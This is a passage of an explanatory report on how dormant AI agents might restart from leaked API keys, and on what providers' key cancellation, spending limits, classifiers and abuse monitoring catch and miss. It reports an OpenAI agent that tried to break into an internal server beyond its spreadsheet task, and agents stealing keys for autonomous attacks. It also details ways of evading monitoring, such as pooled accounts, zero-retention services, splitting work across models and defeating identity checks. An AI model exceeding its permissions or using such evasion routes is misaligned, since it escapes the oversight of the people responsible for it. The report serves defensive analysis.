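Automatic cancellation also makes a decoy experiment harder. If researchers published 100 decoy keys on GitHub and the issuer cancelled 90 before anyone tried them, the average time to theft for the remaining ten would tell the researchers little about the other 90. They would need the issuer's help to keep recording attempts after cancellation. Anthropic, for example, could refuse every call made with a decoy but still log the time of the first one.

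A test relevant to dormant agents would also have to run for much longer than an hour. It should include keys in old versions of files and in copies on other sites, where a scanner might not look. The results should show how many keys still worked after a day, a month and a year, with a separate curve for each issuer and host.

### A key in the files or a key elsewhere

A scaffold-only agent is easiest to restart if its repository contains a readable key, because anyone can then download the folder and run it. But scanners and thieves can also read the key. Theft may shorten the key's life even if no scanner finds the key, because the thief's calls could use up the account's budget or lead the owner to investigate an unexpected bill.

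If the key is stored outside the repository, such as on the developer's laptop, secret scanning won't find it there. A stranger who copies the folder gets the agent's code and notes but can't restart the agent without supplying another key. Providers recommend that all customers keep their keys out of the repository.

Encrypting the key only moves the problem, because the scaffold then needs a second secret to decrypt it, and that secret must also be either in the repository or elsewhere. The agents that stole OpenAI's signing key left the key and the means of decrypting it in the same place. Simply re-encoding a key protects it even less, since GitHub's scanner also recognises Claude keys in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters.

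A repository can sometimes restart its agent even when its files contain no key. Many developers run scheduled jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows, and OpenAI advises them to keep their API key in GitHub's separate store for secrets. A job in the original repository can use that key, so the agent could restart on schedule, but somebody who copied the files would not get the key.

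Either the host or the owner can stop the job. This case is easier to control than a readable key in 30 copies of the same folder, because the restart depends on a single GitHub account.

An agent can be restarted without help from the original account only if the key is readable in its files. On GitHub, an OpenAI or Anthropic key stored this way can be cancelled automatically. Such a restart is therefore most plausible with keys from other issuers, repositories on hosts that only notify the owner, and copies that scanners haven't reached.

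### Limits on time, money and place

Developers can restrict a key before it leaks. An expiry date is the simplest restriction against a dormant agent, because it takes effect without anyone having to act. Anthropic suggests replacing keys about every 90 days. If a developer does this and a key leaks at a random point in its life, it has 45 days left on average. An agent that stayed dormant for six months could no longer use it, provided the developer deactivated the old key and didn't just add a new one.

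Short-lived credentials shorten the period much further. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes a system in which a program proves its identity through a trusted provider and receives a temporary OpenAI token. A token that the agent saved to its repository would soon expire. The scaffold could get another only by running somewhere the trusted provider still recognised, so it could not get one from a stranger's computer.

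Customers can also give OpenAI a list of approved internet addresses, and it will then reject calls from anywhere else, even with a valid key. This would stop a stranger from restarting the agent at home, but it would not stop a forgotten scheduled job on an approved machine.

Narrow permissions help less against a scaffold-only agent, because it mainly needs permission to call a model, and a model key without that permission would be useless to its owner. They can still reduce the damage from theft by preventing a leaked key from reading a company's files or using other services.

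Spending limits determine how long a restarted agent can run. Suppose that the link-checking agent costs a dollar an hour, the rate mentioned earlier for one system, and that the account has a strictly enforced limit of $100 a month. The agent can run for

100 ÷ 1 = 100 hours,

or just over four days, if nobody else uses the account. It could then start again the following month, because the limit resets. A spending limit slows an agent down, but only cancellation of the key removes its access.

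The limit also has to block calls. OpenAI warns that spending alerts alone don't stop traffic and that spending may slightly exceed even a strict limit. Automatic top-ups can have the opposite effect to a limit. Anthropic offers them, charging the owner's card when credit runs low, and advises customers to choose the amount carefully. If the top-ups are large, the owner of a forgotten account could keep paying for an agent that nobody wants.

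### When cancellation breaks a working program

Anthropic tells owners to revoke a key immediately if they suspect a leak, and OpenAI tells them to replace it immediately. Google instead recommends that the owner create a new key, update the program, confirm that it works and only then disable the old key. Automatic cancellation disables the old key first, so the program stays down until somebody notices and installs a replacement.

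That may take ten minutes for a personal project, but the same leak in a hospital's appointment system or a shop's customer service could interrupt work for many people who had nothing to do with it. Strict spending limits carry a similar risk, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate requests.

In a post on Google's developer forum, *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, one developer wrote that an accidental leak had left a production app without a usable key on the day its testers were due to start. The developer had deleted the exposed key but could no longer create another of the same type, so the app needed a change. This may not have been a penalty for the leak, because Google now issues a newer type of key to everyone who creates one in its AI Studio.

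An owner might reasonably prefer to wait. Let p be the chance that a thief uses the key before the owner can replace it, L the expected loss if that happens, and D the cost of an immediate interruption. Considering only their own money, the owner does better with immediate cancellation if

pL > D.

With a 90% chance of theft, a $100 spending limit and an interruption that would cost $1,000, the expected loss pL is $90, so the owner would rather keep the program running. Without a limit, the expected loss can soon exceed the cost of the interruption. Truffle Security cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft.

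But the owner's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. A restarted agent could send spam or attack a server for less than $100. The provider therefore has a reason to cancel the key even when the owner would accept the risk, which is the strongest argument for automatic cancellation.

A provider can sometimes limit the damage by blocking only the dangerous use of a leaked key. Google's documentation describes blocking leaked keys from Gemini and doesn't mention cancelling them for its other services. If a shop's website uses an old key to display a map, blocking that key from Gemini would cut off an agent's access to the model and leave the map working.

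## API providers' records: what abuse monitoring sees and misses

A dormant agent can restart if nobody has cancelled its API key. With each call, starting from the first, it sends the model provider its instructions, notes and recent actions, which include much of the text that a code host would find in the repository. The provider can also tell that someone is now running the agent.

### The first call after a long gap

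Suppose a stranger restarts the link-checking agent on a home computer after it has been dormant for six months. The provider can use the API key to find a customer's account, with its email address, payment details and past use. It can also see the internet address the connection comes from and can tell from the request and reply what the agent is doing.

Providers have seen each of these signals in real cases. The first example in the table comes from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), which is about phishing. The others come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

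| Signal | The link-checking agent | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | A customer's account, unused for six months | The email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages |
| Network origin | An address the account has never used | A reseller logged in through relay servers that it shared with a banned group of accounts |
| Timing | Steady calls, day and night | Thirteen agents collected documents on a schedule |
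| System prompt | The same text as six months ago | Propagandists reused files of instructions almost word for word in hundreds of sessions |
| Memory text | 40 pages done, 60 to go | A hacking group saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions |
| Tool requests | Fetch a web page | Agents made thousands of calls to a program that takes software apart |

None of these signals is conclusive. The agent's real owner, returning to an old project after moving house, would produce the whole middle column.

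Memory text reveals far more when the work is criminal. In autumn 2026, attackers used Artex, an open-source AI tool for security testing, to run agents that stole API keys from exposed AI applications. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found the agents through its network of decoy servers, some of which looked like services for reaching language models. The agents sent these decoys requests that contained their own operating memory, presumably while testing them as a source of model output.

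Amazon could then read how the attackers ran the campaign, including an instruction to grade each stolen credential by what it gave access to. The campaign had begun on 3 October, and Amazon says it disrupted the operation 33 days later, on 5 November. The memory was better evidence of the attackers' aims than of their results. Amazon warned that they had not necessarily breached every target named in the memory.

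### From a suspicious request to a ban

A provider can't have people read every call, so it first screens them with classifiers, which are models that assign text to categories such as permitted and forbidden. The provider can use the result to block a request or to send the account to an investigator. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. Some of their leads come from outside partners and public sources.

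One flag is weak grounds for a ban, particularly for an agent, because agents make so many calls. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless call in 1,000. For an agent that makes 200 harmless calls, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would ban nearly a fifth of such agents. Making many calls also makes a harmful agent more likely to be flagged. If the classifier catches only 1% of its calls, the chance of at least one flag in 200 calls is about 87%. These figures assume that flags are independent, but real flags are less so because each call repeats much of the text of the one before. Even so, a flag is clearly more useful as a reason to review the whole account than as proof of abuse.

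In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which aimed to change how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff investigated further and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

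Abuse is harder for classifiers to detect when every API call looks harmless. An app studio in China used Claude to play members of more than 20 dating apps while advertising that all the members were human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake members talked to at least 25,000 real people. The system prompt looked like one for ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

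Instead of banning a suspicious user outright, Anthropic can ask them to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that don't comply. OpenAI may also ban a person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of an OpenAI statement. These measures all depend on somebody acting on an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June.

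### What the threat reports count

OpenAI mostly counts networks or cases. The October 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives a total of over 40 networks since February 2024, and the June 2025 edition describes ten cases. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and its own investigators found these accounts, and the analysis includes only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to study the attackers' techniques. A network can contain one account or thousands, so you can't tell from these totals which company catches more.

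OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that connected through virtual private networks. It omits the number of accounts and how long OpenAI took to find them. In October 2026 OpenAI banned further groups from Russia and Iran, again without disclosing the number of accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

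Google's reports from earlier in 2026 are mostly about malware and the accounts Google disabled. Its November report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), is about theft of model access.

| Report | Scale | Period | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Over 40 networks | From February 2024 | Bans, with some information shared |
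| Anthropic, on cyber misuse | 832 accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Bans |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Two groups of accounts | Not stated | Bans |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Cases in seven areas of harm | December 2025 to August 2026 | Bans, shared intelligence and new safeguards |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russian and Iranian groups | Articles from July 2025 to October 2026 | Bans |
| Google, November 2026 | Several thefts of model access | 2026 | Mandiant, Google's security company, helped the victims respond |

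Time to detection is the hardest figure to find. The Iranian operation placed articles in real news outlets over about 15 months, but OpenAI may have noticed the operation well before the last article appeared.

Thefts of API keys give a rougher guide. Anthropic describes associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, who used one stolen key for about three weeks. A politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, had a key stolen in March and nobody realised for weeks, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026).

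These figures measure how long the abuse lasted, and in the first two cases the provider may have noticed it before it ended. Companies also chose which cases to publish. Still, an agent that restarts on a stolen key can evidently sometimes run for weeks.

### Stolen and resold access

In an early case of this kind, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the group collected exposed customer credentials, used them to access AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services would do and resold the access. Buyers allegedly used it to make harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

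By 2026 the trade had become more specialised. According to Help Net Security, some groups break into companies, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, where a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier of Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. That is roughly

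1,000,000 ÷ 8 = $125,000 an hour.

An agent that costs a dollar an hour, as assumed earlier, spends money 125,000 times more slowly than the thief, so it might never trigger a billing alert that the thief would trigger within minutes.

Thieves also use stolen access to run agents. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who used it for agents and for a backdoor that queried a model to work out how to carry out its instructions. Pogorelec (2026), citing the security company Bitsight, reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that stolen keys also power an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

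The agents in the July attack had no need to steal access to a model, but the Artex agents that Amazon found did. They put working keys into a shared pool, and the pool paid for the model calls that found more keys. Let v be the value of the model use that an average stolen key provides before somebody cancels it, and c the cost of finding another working key. The pool can sustain itself if

v ≥ c.

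If a stolen key provides $100 of use and finding another costs $20, each key covers the cost of finding five more. If providers cancel keys after $10 of use, the campaign runs out of keys. A provider can therefore end such a campaign without preventing every theft, provided it cancels keys before they have provided enough use to cover the cost of replacing them.

A thief who uses a stolen key is also hard to spot, because the provider's records show his calls under the owner's account. The hacker who used stolen keys for a month mixed his calls with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic says the keys in its cases came from customers' systems and the attackers never broke into Anthropic's own.

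Other sellers call themselves relays or "transfer stations", and pass customers' requests on to US models at a discount. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays $61, or under two cents for each dollar of use. Lenhard's own figure of 13 cents of use per dollar spent doesn't fit these prices. The ten cheapest relays on his list have median discounts of over 94%, and it is hard to see how a seller could offer that while paying full price for access.

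Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to another company's model and stole its customers' login details. A person who restarted an agent through such a service might unknowingly change the agent's model and expose its other credentials to theft.

### Thousands of accounts for one operator

Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of using the largest networks in its September report to collect Claude's replies without permission, as training data for their own models. The companies allegedly spread their requests over large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The averages in this table assume that every account was active throughout the period.

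| Company accused | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

Many ordinary users make six requests a day, so an account in the last row might look normal by itself. So Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network, and tries to identify the organisation behind them before it acts. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the same relays serve several customers.

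A scaffold-only agent needs only one account at a time. If its operator buys access from a relay with thousands of accounts, the relay can replace a banned one without any change to the agent's files.

### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says those safeguards would have flagged the activity behind the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

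The strongest part of the claim is that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, classifiers would have flagged the high-risk replies in ExploitGym, the hacking test. This is plausible because the test asks for working attacks, so a classifier could react to the assignment itself. The result is weaker evidence about agents with harmless assignments. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that was only supposed to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into the internal package server to get internet access. Its task looked innocent, so a classifier would have had to recognise the attempted break-in.

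OpenAI also tested the system prompt and scaffold of Codex. In preliminary experiments, they could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its usual level. Suppose that half of all agents attack without these measures and 0.5% attack with them. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance of at least one attack is still

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

One attack may be enough if the agent shares what it steals, as agents did in July. But far fewer attackers would do less damage and be easier to investigate.

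Another safeguard, "auto-review", has a second model check tool calls that need special permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Auto-review and the system prompt are both part of Codex, so a scaffold-only agent that calls the same model through OpenAI's API from its own code doesn't have to use either. Of the three safeguards, only the classifiers would necessarily still apply.

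OpenAI ran these tests itself. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings of the wider investigation, and researchers from METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI cites neither for these results in its discussion of the safeguards. It also gives no false-alarm rate. A more convincing test would let outsiders run the July records and records from harmless agents through the production system, then count the attacks it caught and the agents it wrongly stopped.

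Anthropic's cases are another reason for caution, because they show that a public service can host serious attacks for some time before its provider stops them. The attackers used publicly available models with production safeguards, and some carried out intrusions for weeks. However, Anthropic's safeguards differ from OpenAI's, and people directed many of these attacks.

### Where the provider's view ends

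When an agent calls a model through a cloud company or a reseller, the intermediary keeps some of the evidence. Anthropic found one account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account's email address and payment details could identify the relay but not the person behind a particular agent.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, so the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. A classifier can still check the text as it passes through, but an investigator can't read it later. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with these agreements after the bans. If an agent went dormant, the provider would also have no earlier text to compare with the notes that arrive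 six months later. A stored hash of the system prompt would help only if nobody had edited the prompt.

Providers also can't see the work that an operator gives to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's full October 2025 report describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other video models. In the chikungunya case, the platform used a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic did not see the requests it would most have wanted to see.

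Lawful agents can leave records that look like those of malicious ones. A company that checks its own website every night will make regular calls with the same system prompt and a growing file of notes. A security tester may run the same public hacking tools as a criminal, and the provider may never see the contract that permits it. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search for agents that resume old tasks would probably turn up an even larger share of legitimate work, because it would not be aimed at such institutions.

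### Identity checks and shared signals

Identity checks make it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts. They are less useful if the agent holds a leaked key, because the key's owner may have already passed the check. A new check could still alert the owner, who might then cancel the key.

Determined criminals can also get through identity checks. Anthropic describes a group that automated the process of passing them on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and collected the verified accounts for later use. Amazon found a separate Artex campaign that used live deepfake video against such checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The checks may still be worthwhile if each false identity costs more than the operator can earn from it.

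Honest users bear part of the cost. Suppose that a provider asks the holders of 10,000 suspicious accounts for identification, that 9,000 of them are honest, and that 5% of those can't or won't supply it. The provider then shuts out

9,000 × 0.05 = 450

honest people. They might include refugees without valid documents, or journalists who don't want their names linked to their research. The provider also has to protect the documents that everyone else sends.

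Keeping records for longer would help investigators recognise an old agent, but it would also preserve other people's private information. The requests that Chinese companies allegedly sent to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who didn't know Anthropic would receive this information. Anthropic argues that its most capable biology services need some data retention and a trusted-user programme. Such measures are easier to justify for a small, dangerous field than for every agent that keeps notes.

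Providers can share signals without sharing whole conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a group in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating-app studio had used their models. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that attackers broke into a store of customers' keys held by the maker of OpenCode, a coding tool, on 16 October 2026, and that the maker then contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It warned affected customers the next day, but some had already been charged more than $1,000.

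For a scaffold-only agent, the most useful signals for providers to share would be its leaked keys, its internet addresses and a fingerprint of its system prompt. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a harmless agent and three others copy the label, its owner has four bans to appeal. Each provider should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to investigate.

### What outsiders have confirmed

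Providers hold most of the evidence behind their reports, so outsiders can usually check only what left traces elsewhere. For example, a second OpenAI case study titled *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes an overlap with attacks on diplomats in South Korea that the security company Trellix had already described.

| Claim | Who reports it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip and independently confirmed identities |
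| Phishing and malware work on ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI | Proofpoint, Volexity and Trellix described overlapping activity |
| Russian espionage through hotel networks | Anthropic | Microsoft reported on the same method in July 2026 |
| Fraudulent accounts run for Chinese AI companies | Anthropic, a competitor of those companies | Lenhard describes the relay market, which supports the method but not the names |
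| Production safeguards would have flagged the July activity | OpenAI | OpenAI cites no outside test of the safeguards |

Verizon's annual report on data breaches also includes some of Anthropic's findings on the 832 accounts, but those findings still come from Anthropic's account records.

An accurate record of what someone typed can still describe events that never happened. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, who said this shortcut helped get them caught. A Peruvian news outlet had reported on one of the school events the operators claimed to have arranged. But the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been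 involved, and OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.
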